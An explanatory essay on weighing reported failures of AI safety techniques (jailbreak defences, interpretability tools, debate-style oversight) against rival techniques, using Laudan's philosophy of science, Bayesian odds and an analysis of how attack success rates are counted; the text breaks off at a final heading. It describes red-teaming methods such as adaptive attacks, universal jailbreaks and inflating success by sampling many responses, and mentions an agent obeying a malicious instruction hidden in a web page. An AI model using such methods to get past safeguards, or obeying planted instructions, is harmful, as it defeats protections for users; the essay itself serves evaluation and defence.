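# Interpreting reported failures of AI safety techniques against rival techniques

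## What counts as a reported failure and a rival technique

An AI safety technique is a method for making an AI system safer or easier to check. Examples include filters that block dangerous requests, tools for reading a model's internal workings, and procedures that help a person judge an AI's answers. Researchers often report that such a technique has failed, and developers, funders and regulators use these reports to decide which techniques to rely on, pay for or drop.

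A developer may have to choose between two defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. One defence has a published failure, and the other has never faced an outside test. The published failure might resemble the one that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, found in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across most harmful requests in a domain. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then pushed several updates, but AISI could not verify how well the final fix worked. If the developer simply counts failures, the defence with no outside tests will look better.

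GPT-5.5's later record shows how badly that count could mislead. In July 2026 Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, reported on tests that the research nonprofit FAR.AI had run with one common set of attacks on several companies' models. They found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 and hundreds in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the developer's untested option had safeguards like Grok's, the failure count would have pointed to the much weaker defence. (OpenAI's updates may explain part of GPT-5.5's good result. So may FAR.AI's method, which left out attacks that adapt to their target.)

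### Three families of technique

Jailbreak defences are meant to stop people from misusing a model. Developers train the model to refuse malicious requests and add monitors that catch harmful outputs before the user sees them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also mentions safeguards that detect and ban malicious users. A jailbreak defence fails when it lets a harmful answer through. The consequences depend on what the safeguards were there to prevent, according to Microsoft's threat intelligence team, which Kumari cites in *Explained*. AISI adds that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. A defence can also block too much. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which compares defences and their combinations, excluded those that made the model unacceptably less useful before testing the rest against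 attacks.

Interpretability methods are tools for finding out what goes on inside a model. Researchers hope to use them to debug puzzling behaviour or to detect when a model is only pretending to go along with its training. These methods can fail even without an attacker. Sometimes they do no better than a simpler tool. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features from a large set, did worse than a simple classifier called a linear probe at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Interpretability methods can also produce misleading explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, describes how several methods can produce plausible-looking explanations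 of networks with random, untrained weights. This kind of failure is harder to catch than losing to a simpler tool because the explanation looks fine to the person reading it.

Oversight protocols are procedures for supervising AI systems whose answers the supervisor could not easily check alone. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer. A protocol fails when it leads the judge to a wrong verdict, and whether it does depends a good deal on who the judge is. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives its main result in its title, but its questions did not require the long, multi-step reasoning where people most need oversight to work.

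### Four kinds of report

A report of failure may rest on a single example, a failure rate, a comparison in which the technique did worse than a rival, or an incident in use. These four kinds of evidence support different conclusions, though people tend to treat them all as showing that a technique "doesn't work".

A single verified example shows that a defence can fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers often use red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as an "existence proof" of this sort, without trying to measure anything. Such an example does not show whether the defence is better or worse than a rival, because the rival may fail too. By December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so the existence of a jailbreak did not distinguish those systems from one another.

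An example can even count in a technique's favour, if it is the only failure in a large test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the formula. Suppose that a tester tries 520 prompts and wants to know whether the model answers harmfully 1% of the time or only 0.5% of the time. The tester sees exactly one harmful answer. Dividing the probability of that result at the higher rate by its probability at the lower rate gives

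2 × (0.99 / 0.995)^519 ≈ 0.15,

which favours the lower rate by about seven to one. A model with the higher rate should have produced about five harmful answers, and the tester saw one. The verdict flips when harm is rarer. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same calculation gives 1.54, and the single failure counts mildly against the model. Someone who hears about the one failure, and nothing about the 519 prompts that went well, cannot tell which of these situations applies.

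The usual failure rate for jailbreak defences is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the denominator is the number of goals, not the number of attacks. Testers who make fifty attempts at each goal, and count the goal as achieved if any attempt works, will get a higher ASR than testers who make one attempt at each, even on an identical system. An ASR is also only an estimate of how the system would fare beyond the test. By itself, it supports a claim about one system under one attack procedure and one scoring rule.

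*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the procedure matters. The team retested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using stronger attacks adapted to each defence. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. This is strong evidence that the earlier near-zero figures were weak evidence of how the defences would perform against determined attackers. The results do not show which defence is best, because the team followed each original paper's evaluation procedure and warned that its figures were not necessarily comparable between defences.

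A head-to-head comparison addresses part of this problem by giving rivals the same test. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. The random attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert-guided attacks yielded 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set yielded any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are good evidence of how the four products rank against readily available attacks, but weaker evidence about techniques, because a product may combine several safeguards. AISI also attributes most of the variation between systems to how much effort and money companies spend on building and testing their defences.

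Which technique does better can also depend on the test conditions, so a result reported for only one condition can mislead. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards against one family of attacks, then against another with a thirtieth of the budget. Six let fewer attacks through the second time, as one would expect, but the seventh, a guard model that screens requests, let more through. In oversight, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a protocol in which the advisers work through their disagreements together. Debate lost by 6.3% on average when the judge was the weakest model in the study, but won by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges.

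Incidents in use are failures of deployed systems. They show that a failure can happen outside testing, and they can expose gaps in the tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, offers its records partly as a way to check which kinds of real failure an evaluation covers.

Incident counts support much weaker conclusions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the steps by which an incident enters a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as a failure of AI, and record and report it, and then the report has to reach the database and fit its scope. A dramatic injury to an English-speaking consumer with good lawyers is likely to be included, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026),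 a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases that rely on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A safeguard in a famous product will therefore attract more reports than an obscure rival with the same failure rate. The same problem arises in aviation, where NASA states that reports to its voluntary system, which *The Agent Incident Registry* cites as a precedent, cannot yield an estimate of total frequency or a stable trend.

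### Rivals, baselines and unresolved failures

A rival technique is another method, possibly a very simple one, for the same purpose. Whether two methods are rivals depends on the task. A linear probe competes directly with a sparse autoencoder at detecting harmful intent, because the researcher already knows what to look for and can train the probe on labelled examples. They compete less directly when nobody yet knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues found sparse autoencoders useful for noticing unwanted patterns in their own training data, although they thought simpler methods might have found the patterns too.

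A baseline is the simple or standard method against which researchers measure a technique. The linear probe was both a baseline and a rival, but other baselines serve only for comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored almost as well on interpretability, at 0.87 against 0.90, though nobody would choose one as a safety tool. The result undermines the scores that people had cited in favour of sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't show what to use instead.

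An unresolved failure is one that the technique's developers have not yet fixed or explained. OpenAI says that when someone reports a jailbreak of its GPT-5.6 models, it reproduces the attack, mitigates it and tests again. A jailbreak that passes through all of these steps is resolved, at least for that attack. The public record shows only some of these steps for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, since OpenAI made updates but no outsider confirmed the last one. AISI notes that developers cannot patch a jailbreak in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, once the model is out. In interpretability research, a missing fix may mean a dead end or just an early stage, because, as Smith and colleagues write, it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". It also matters whether anyone else has a fix. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan reserved the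 word "anomaly" for a problem that one theory has not solved and a rival has.

### What to ask before a report changes a ranking

A developer choosing between two defences should first check what the testers counted as a success. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), testers had to find a strategy that worked on all eight target queries, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. An attack that succeeded on seven of eight requests would be universal by FAR.AI's definition but would not meet the requirement in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

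How to interpret a result also depends on how hard the testers looked. AISI describes universal jailbreaks of two models released six months apart. One took an expert 10 minutes and the other more than seven hours, a difference that a record saying only "jailbroken" would omit. A report of no failures needs the same scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean that the risks are low, particularly when testers had limited access or resources. Kaur calculates that zero failures in 520 independent trials puts the failure rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence for prompts like those in the test, but there is no such bound for the developer's untested defence.

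The developer also has to know which rival the technique was compared with. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate beat consultancy on three of five pairings of models and made no difference on the other two. A single independent critique, with no rebuttals, gave most of the same benefit with less compute, so the case for choosing full debate over a single critique is much weaker than the case for choosing it over consultancy.

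In the same experiment, on the two pairings where debate did not help, the judges checked claims far less often once a critic had joined the exchange, so the fault may lie with those judges as much as with debate. Incident records seldom settle where the fault lies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, assigns each incident one primary failure, the most immediate one, and does not count contributing failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to show broad trends but often too little to identify a cause.

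The last question is how serious the failure is. FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), says that the test did not measure how useful a jailbroken answer would be to a real attacker. Two defences with equal counts could therefore allow very different amounts of harm. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

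## When an unresolved failure counts against a technique

Suppose a jailbreak defence fails a test, and nobody has shown that any rival would pass it. Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), a book about how scientists choose between theories, implies that the failure should not count against the defence. Laudan was writing about sciences such as physics and geology, and his rule is a good guide to some decisions about AI safety techniques but a bad guide to others.

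### Laudan's rule

Laudan treated theories as answers to problems. Many of these are empirical, meaning they are questions about the world, such as why heavy bodies fall. Moser (1991) explains in *Scientific Rationality and Progress* that Laudan called an empirical problem solved if some theory had solved it, and unsolved if none had. A problem was an anomaly for a theory if that theory had not solved it but a rival had.

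To compare theories, Laudan proposed adding up the empirical problems that each one solves, then subtracting its anomalies and its conceptual problems, such as internal contradictions:

effectiveness = solved problems − anomalies − conceptual problems

More important problems count for more. An anomaly is worse if the experimental result is far from what the theory predicted, or if the theory has gone a long time without solving it. A problem that no theory has solved does not appear in the formula, so it counts against none of them. Once one theory solves it, it counts as a solved problem for that theory and an anomaly for each of its rivals.

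Universal jailbreaks were an unsolved problem by Laudan's rule while AISI had found them in every system it tested. FAR.AI's attacks then produced hundreds in Grok 4.5 but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so universal jailbreaks became an anomaly for Grok's safeguards, at least for those attacks.

Every theory has unsolved problems, which is one reason to set them aside. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that if every failure to fit the evidence justified rejection, "all theories ought to be rejected at all times" (quoted in Kline's 1988 *On The Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*). It can also be unclear which theory should have solved the problem. Caamaño-Alegre cites Laudan's example of Brownian motion, the jittery movement of tiny particles in a liquid, in *Making Sense of Non-Refuting Anomalies*. In the nineteenth century, biologists, chemists and physicists all looked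 for an explanation, and until someone found one it was hard to say whose theories had failed.

When an AI agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, it is also hard to tell what was at fault. It might be the model's training, the filter that screened the page, or whoever gave the agent permission to act. If a rival system resists the same instruction, developers can look for the cause in the differences between the two systems.

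These reasons are not a proof. Kline points out that Laudan's book contains no explicit argument for its principle that people should always evaluate theories by comparing them with competitors.

### Refuting and non-refuting failures

A theory can have an anomaly without predicting anything false. Newton's mechanics was consistent with the planets all orbiting the sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, but it did not explain this, although Kepler's and Descartes's astronomies had. Laudan called this a non-refuting anomaly, in contrast to a refuting one, where an observation contradicts the theory. Laplace later explained the planets' shared direction by keeping Newton's laws and adding the hypothesis that the solar system had formed from a rotating cloud.

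A refuting failure contradicts a claim that a safety technique's developers have made about it. For example, if they report that a filter stops 99% of attacks, and testers get 60% of similar attacks past it, the developers' figure was wrong or is out of date. A non-refuting failure is consistent with the developers' claims but shows that the technique cannot do something people reasonably wanted from it. Smith and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent. This counted against autoencoders because a rival technique did the job better, although it did not contradict the claim that an autoencoder can rewrite a model's activations as a few active features.

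Developers could dismiss any failure that doesn't refute their technique by saying afterwards that they never meant it for that task. Caamaño-Alegre proposes a test that would prevent this for theories. A phenomenon falls within a theory's domain if the theory's concepts can describe it and it either resembles the theory's standard applications or is closely connected to them causally. The planets' shared direction of orbit falls within the domain of Newtonian mechanics, because the theory already covered the paths of comets and any likely explanation would involve forces acting on the planets.

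The test also applies fairly well to safety techniques. If a filter exists to catch requests for help with weapons, failing to catch those requests in French counts against it, even if its developers tested it only in English. Theft of the model's files does not count against the filter, because the filter is not meant to prevent theft.

### Acceptance and pursuit

A developer can stop relying on a technique and still keep working on it. Laudan's distinction between acceptance and pursuit allows for this. He thought that scientists should accept the theories that solve problems most effectively now, but that it is always rational to pursue a research tradition (a family of related theories) that is improving faster than its rivals.

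In *The Philosophy of Progress*, a reply to three critics, Laudan (1981) argued that sixteenth-century astronomers had good reason to work on Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun, but not yet to accept it, given the evidence they had. He took the same view of continental drift in the 1930s. A theory's later success does not show that its first supporters were right to accept it when they did.

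The best defence to use now may not be the best one to fund. Suppose that over a year, defence A goes from stopping 20% of attacks to 50%, while defence B goes from 78% to 80%. A company that has to protect users today should choose B, but a funder may do better to back A. A report that A still lets half of all attacks through is a strong argument against relying on it but a weak argument against funding it. OpenAI's updates after the GPT-5.5 jailbreak concerned a product that people were already using, whereas Google DeepMind's decision to put less work into sparse autoencoders was about which research to pursue.

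The rule for pursuit depends on the period over which one measures improvement. Moser notes that Laudan distinguished a tradition's rate of progress over a given period from its general progress, which is the difference between its oldest and newest versions. A technique may have improved quickly this year but little overall since its first version.

von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the rule with special attention to the controversy over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. New approaches are an awkward case for any rule based on past progress, because a method that is two months old has hardly any. Laudan's wording does leave some room for them. It makes it rational to back the fastest-improving approach, but does not make it irrational to back another one.

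An unsolved problem can be a good reason to pursue a technique that might solve it. A failure that affects every defence may make no difference when choosing which one to rely on today. But fixing it may be the most valuable work to fund, because a technique that did so would do something no rival can.

### Objections to the rule

Other philosophers gave unsolved problems more weight than Laudan did. According to the textbook chapter *The Laws of Scientific Change*, Karl Popper held that scientists should reject a theory as soon as an observation contradicts its predictions. Kuhn thought that scientists could reasonably tolerate anomalies for years, and would give up a theory only when they had another to replace it. But he thought a problem could count as an anomaly before any rival had solved it, because anomalies often prompt people to look for a rival. Imre Lakatos allowed scientists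 to protect a theory's core by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the changes enabled the theory to explain the anomaly. He took failure to do this as a sign that their research programme was degenerating. If someone reported a new jailbreak, a follower of Popper would reject the defence and a follower of Kuhn would probably keep patching it. A follower of Lakatos would want to know whether the patches also stopped attacks that their developers had not seen.

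Mercury's orbit is a difficult case for Laudan. Astronomers discovered in 1859 that the orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newtonian mechanics predicted, and nobody had a satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity in 1915. By Laudan's definition, the discrepancy was not an anomaly for Newton's theory during those 56 years. It became one only when Einstein explained it, although neither the planet's behaviour nor Newton's theory had changed. The philosopher Alan Musgrave raised this objection in 1979, and Caamaño-Alegre agrees with him that a problem can cast doubt on a theory whether or not a rival has solved it.

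The objection is good, but it refutes only part of Laudan's rule. An astronomer in 1890 choosing a theory to predict orbits would still have chosen Newton's, and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit was no reason to choose another. But an astronomer who wanted to know whether Newton's theory was correct, or whether to trust it about Mercury, had good reason to worry.

Krips's *Some Problems for "Progress and Its Problems"* (*Philosophy of Science*, 1980) argued that Laudan's non-refuting anomalies were not really a new discovery, because more traditional approaches could already handle them. As Caamaño-Alegre describes the argument, if rejecting a hypothesis is the only way to explain some fact, given everything else we know, then the hypothesis is probably false. The argument does not require an established rival that has already solved the problem.

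Laudan distrusted probabilistic accounts of failed predictions. Scientists derive a prediction from a theory together with other assumptions, so a false prediction shows only that something in the combination is wrong. Laudan discussed this difficulty, which goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem, in *How About Bust?* (1997). Some philosophers thought that probabilities could settle which part to blame. On their view, scientists should keep the theory and blame the assumptions if the theory was much more probable than the assumptions to begin with.

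Laudan thought that this excused the theory too easily. When astronomers in the 1840s found that Uranus was straying from its predicted path, Adams and Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, rather than simply declaring that Newton was right and some other assumption was wrong. In 1846 Galle found the planet, Neptune. If no planet had turned up, Newton's theory would have been in doubt. Laudan concluded that scientists may blame something other than the theory only after they have found a new assumption that explains the failure and can be tested independently.

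Developers should have to meet the same condition. Suppose a filter fails and its developers blame gaps in the training data. They need to fill the gaps, show that the filter now works, and then test it on attacks other than the one that broke it. Outsiders lacked this independent evidence for OpenAI's final fix to GPT-5.5.

Laudan also described a worst case, in which nobody can find any combination of theory and assumptions that deals with the failure. He argued that scientists should then suspend belief in both. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring system in his 1977 book, where a problem that nobody has solved does not count against a theory. For a developer, suspending belief would mean not relying on the technique until someone has explained the failure, even if no better technique is available.

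Another complaint was that Laudan had left truth out. He counted a problem as solved if a theory entailed a description of what needed explaining, whether or not the theory was true. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (Koertge, 1981) imagines two inmates of a madhouse who have both read Laudan. One asks why he is Napoleon. The other tells him that he is the greatest person who ever lived, and that Napoleon was too. The answer has the right logical form and pleases the inmate who asked, so by the standards of the madhouse they have made progress.

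Laudan replied that truth is no use as a goal, because nobody can recognise a true theory or even tell whether one theory is closer to the truth than another. He said people should judge rival theories by the best methods available at the time, rather than by any standards they liked, even though better methods may come along later.

This reply is weaker when applied to safety techniques. Testers can often check whether a defence let a harmful answer through, whereas nobody can inspect a theory of gravity and see that it is true. Testers can therefore measure more than how one defence compares with another. Their measurements are imperfect, especially for untried attacks, but a developer who ignores them is much like Koertge's inmates. A company that writes both the defence and the test, and keeps adjusting the defence until it passes, will make progress by its own standards regardless of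 how well the defence withstands outside attacks.

Moser raised the related worry that, under Laudan's scoring system, a narrow change made only to deal with one problem counts as progress if it raises the theory's score. Similarly, a patch that blocks one published jailbreak and nothing else would improve a defence's record. Laudan's later demand for independent evidence deals with much of this worry. Moser also objected that the account is circular, because Laudan defines rationality in terms of progress but needs standards of rationality to decide which solutions are adequate. A developer can avoid this circularity by stating before the test what the defence has to achieve.

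### What scientists have done

Kline argues that scientists sometimes reject a theory before they have a replacement, contrary to a wider tradition that includes Laudan and Kuhn. Kuhn argued that they never do, because every theory has anomalies and scientists cannot tell which are serious, since the fault may always lie with some other assumption. Kline replies that this shows only that scientists cannot refute a theory conclusively. They may still have enough evidence to reject it, for example when the other assumptions are extremely probable.

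Kline's clearest example is about the dark lines in the sun's spectrum. In the early nineteenth century, David Brewster and John Herschel thought that gases around the sun absorbed the missing light. James Forbes reasoned that light from the sun's edge passes through more of this gas, so it should have more and broader dark lines. He found no difference during an eclipse in 1836. Other scientists agreed that the theory had failed, and so did Brewster after repeating the work, although nobody had a replacement. Kline treats this as a counterexample for hypotheses, and uses James Clerk Maxwell's work on the kinetic theory of gases as an example for larger theories. Maxwell could not make the theory predict how much heat different gases absorb. He tried to prove that no internal structure of the atoms would fix it, and concluded that the theory was beyond repair.

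Both failures were later resolved. Kirchhoff explained the dark lines in 1859 by absorption in the sun's atmosphere, much as Brewster and Herschel had supposed, and the kinetic theory survived once quantum mechanics had explained the heat measurements. Scientists can evidently reject a theory without having a better one, and may have good reasons to do so, but they can be wrong about whether anyone will be able to repair it. This is a good argument for Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it, since someone can stop relying on an idea and still work on it.

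Laudan wanted historians to test claims of this kind. In *Scientific Change* (1986), Laudan and colleagues listed many theses from Kuhn, Lakatos, Laudan and others, including that scientists never reject a set of guiding assumptions unless an alternative is available. Historians then compared theses from the project with episodes from the history of science. Engelhard (1992), in *Anomaly, Paradox and Progress*, lists the thesis that an anomaly "becomes acute only if a rival theory explains it", which is very close to Laudan's rule.

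The evidence supported a weaker claim. As Engelhard summarises it, scientists take a problem with a theory seriously but do not abandon the theory immediately. They usually look for a solution that is more than a makeshift fix. If they cannot find one, they are likely to give up the theory even without a rival, though a rival that can explain the problem makes this more likely.

The historical evidence is also limited. In a seminar handout, *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, Perry (2022) points out that the case studies came only from the physical sciences and that each had a single author. The project also tested how scientists behave, not how they ought to. Even a perfect match with history would not settle whether a company should treat a jailbreak as astronomers treated Mercury, when a wrong decision could put a dangerous product in people's hands.

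### Ranking and required standards

Laudan's rule goes wrong when a failure contradicts developers' claims about their own technique. The retests by Nasr and colleagues undermined the near-zero attack success rates reported in earlier papers, and would have done so even if every other defence were just as weak. A buyer who had relied on the original figures would need to reconsider using the defence, even if its ranking stayed the same.

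The rule also fails when one of the options is not to deploy. Suppose a company will release a model only if its defence lets through at most 5% of harmful requests. Defence A lets through 2% and defence B lets through 4%, so both meet the standard. Testers then discover a new type of attack that neither defence can stop, and the figures rise to 12% and 14%. A is still two percentage points better despite the shared flaw, but neither defence now meets the standard, so the company should not release the model with either.

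Treating non-deployment as a rival technique would defeat the purpose of Laudan's rule, which is to set some jailbreaks aside. The public cannot jailbreak an unreleased model, so non-deployment "solves" the problem of jailbreaks, and every jailbreak would then count as an anomaly for every defence. Non-deployment also deprives people of whatever benefits the model would have brought them. A required standard handles the decision about whether to release a model more directly, by specifying how much risk a company or regulator will accept in return for those benefits.

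Sometimes all that matters is how techniques rank against each other. Once a company has released an open-weight model and people have downloaded it, withholding it is no longer an option. A firm that is going to run the model anyway should use the best defence it can get, even if that defence would not have met a sensible standard for release.

### How far a failure should shift the odds

Laudan's rule gives an unresolved failure no weight at all in a ranking. Probability theory makes it possible to give it some weight, depending on the test. Let A and B be two techniques, one of which is better than the other, and suppose that someone reports a failure of A. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that A is better in light of the report:

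P(A better | failure) = P(failure | A better) × P(A better) / P(failure)

The same formula holds for B. Dividing one by the other removes P(failure) and leaves

new odds = old odds × P(failure | A better) / P(failure | B better),

where the odds are the probability that A is better divided by the probability that B is better. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how likely A was to fail the test if A is the better technique with how likely it was to fail if B is.

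If a test breaks almost every technique, A's failure on it is almost no help in choosing between A and its rival. For example, A might have a 0.95 chance of failing if it is the better technique and a 0.98 chance if it is the worse one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97. A developer who had put the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of A would now put them at about 2.9 to 1, which lowers the probability that A is better from 75% to 74%.

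A second test might discriminate better between good techniques and bad ones. Suppose A has a 0.2 chance of failing this test if it is the better technique and a 0.8 chance if it is the worse one, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.25. A failure then changes the odds from 3 to 1 in favour of A to 4 to 3 against it, and the probability that A is better falls from 75% to 43%. About 45 independent failures on the first test would move the odds as far as this one failure. Forty-five reports of much the same attack would not be enough, because they would not be independent.

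The rival's result matters too. Suppose that B faces the same test, that B is as likely to fail as A would be in its place, and that the two results are independent once we know which technique is better. The odds that A is better then change by the following factors.

| Result | Test that breaks almost everything | Test that discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| A fails, B not tested | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| A and B both fail | 1 | 1 |
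| A fails, B passes | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| A passes, B not tested | 2.5 | 4 |

If both techniques fail, the odds between them don't change, and if B passes, A's failure counts heavily against A. Both results fit Laudan's rule. But Laudan's definition of an unsolved problem covers both a problem that every rival has failed to solve and a problem that no rival has been tested on. If B has not been tested, A's failure can still be good evidence that B is better. A developer in this position should test B if possible, because the result will either cancel the evidence against A or make it much stronger.

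The bottom row of the table shows that a very hard test is more useful when a technique passes it than when it fails. Almost every technique fails this test, so a failure hardly changes the odds, but a pass multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.02, or 2.5.

These calculations are only as good as their input probabilities. Laudan doubted that anyone could estimate how likely some evidence would be if a theory were false, because indefinitely many other theories might be true instead. Comparing two named techniques avoids part of this difficulty, but "B is better" could still mean slightly better or a hundred times better. A developer can get rough figures from how other techniques did on the same test. The conclusion often holds even if these figures are somewhat wrong. If the chances of failure on the discriminating test were really 0.3 and 0.7, the odds would be multiplied by 0.43 instead of 0.25,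 and the failure would still count clearly against A.

The developer also has to consider how the failure was found. If thousands of people attack a popular defence for a year, the chance of a reported failure will be close to 1 whether it is the better defence or the worse one. The report then has about as little effect on the ranking as a failure on the very hard test.

A similar calculation applies to whether a technique meets a required standard. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a defence lets through 1% of harmful requests, which is acceptable, or 5%, which is not. Testers try 100 independent requests and report that at least one got through. The chance of this is 63% if the rate is 1% and 99% if it is 5%, so the report lowers the odds that the defence is acceptable to about 0.64 times their previous value. If the standard allows no failures, a single verified failure reduces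 the odds to zero. Neither calculation uses the results of rival defences.

### Who draws up the list of problems

Comparing techniques by the problems they solve requires a list of problems, and the choice of list can decide the result. Koertge objected that Laudan had no good account of what belongs on the list. For Laudan, a fact poses a problem only if someone feels that it deserves an explanation. Supporters of the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston mostly saw no need to explain why some things get heavier when they burn. As Koertge reads Laudan, the extra weight was therefore no problem for their theory. Supporters of the oxygen theory had little interest in the essence of metals, so failing to explain it did not count against their theory.

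Developers can shorten their own lists in the same way. A company that cares only whether its filter stops dangerous requests may not record how often the filter blocks harmless ones. Laudan admitted that his approach still needed clear criteria for telling problems apart and deciding how much each should count.

Anthropic's August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, for example, covered ten alignment failures (cases where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend). Human researchers covered only seven of the ten, and Anthropic declined to call the result a direct comparison of the human and automated researchers.

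Anthropic was right to be cautious, because scoring both groups out of ten would treat the three failures that the human researchers did not cover as failures they could not fix. Scoring both groups on the seven they had in common would be fairer, but it would reveal little about the other three, which might have been harder or easier for people than the rest. To rank the groups on all ten, someone would have to test human researchers on the three missing failures, with similar time and resources.

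## Counting successful jailbreaks

Researchers usually compare two attack success rates to show that a rival technique has overcome a failure. Each rate depends on how safe the system is, but also on how the testers chose their requests, how many responses they collected and how well their judge recognised a success. Attacks can therefore succeed 60% of the time against one defence and 46% of the time against another even when the two systems are equally safe.

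### How testers produce a rate

Testers start with a list of harmful requests, such as asking for help with a phishing website. They apply an attack, usually by changing the wording of each request or the model's settings, and collect one or more responses. A judge marks each response as a success or a failure for the attacker. The testers then turn the marks for each request into one verdict and divide the number of successful verdicts by the number of requests.

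That last step can change the result a great deal. Suppose testers collect ten responses to each of 100 requests, and the judge marks 60 of the 1,000 responses as successes, spread over 30 requests. If a request counts as a success when at least one of its ten responses does, the attack success rate is 30%. With only one response per request, the testers could have expected a rate of about 6%.

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that a rate is meant to estimate. For Chouldechova and colleagues, it is the probability that an attack of a given kind succeeds. A threat model defines this probability by specifying what counts as a harmful response, which requests attackers are likely to make, and what access and resources they have. The test uses a judge as a proxy for the definition of harm and a list of requests as a proxy for everything attackers might ask.

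They compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about these figures because of what they imply for future patients. No one would accept comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part.

A comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the difference between the two estimands would support the claim if we knew both exactly. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. A larger test reduces random error but does not help meet either condition.

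### One response or 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example comes from a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The attack from Huang's team, which varied the settings that control how the model generates text, had a success rate of 0.89. An established attack called GCG, which searches for text to add to the request, had a success rate of 0.31.

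For GCG, the team scored one response to each request. For their own attack, they collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose that each response to a request has the same probability p of being a success, and that the responses are independent. One response fails with probability 1 − p, so all K responses fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

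1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 0.01 and K is 392, this gives 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. An attack that works once in a hundred tries would have a success rate of 1% if the testers counted as they did for GCG, and 98% if they counted as they did for Huang's attack.

This does not prove that GCG is the better attack. GCG also used a lot of computation, running 500 search steps for each request to produce one response. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 intermediate versions and counted a success if any of them worked.

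In practice p varies between requests, and the variation matters as much as the average. A model that always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80 has a success rate of 20% however many times the testers ask. A model with a 20% chance of complying with each request also scores 20% on a single response, but its rate is almost 100% if the testers make each request 49 times.

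Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they repeated Huang's experiment with 49 responses to each request under each setting. As they made the model's output more random, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 kept rising. Some requests became less likely to succeed, but many others went from almost no chance to a small one, which was enough to make a success likely over 49 tries. Huang's team had concluded that some settings made the model more vulnerable, but the rerun suggests that the gain came mostly from combining random output with many tries.

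Either way of counting can be right, depending on the attacker. Sampling a single response reasonably models someone who asks once and gives up, while sampling 392 might represent someone who uses a script and isn't worried about losing their account. A developer comparing two defences needs figures that assume the same attacker.

### Asking again as a baseline

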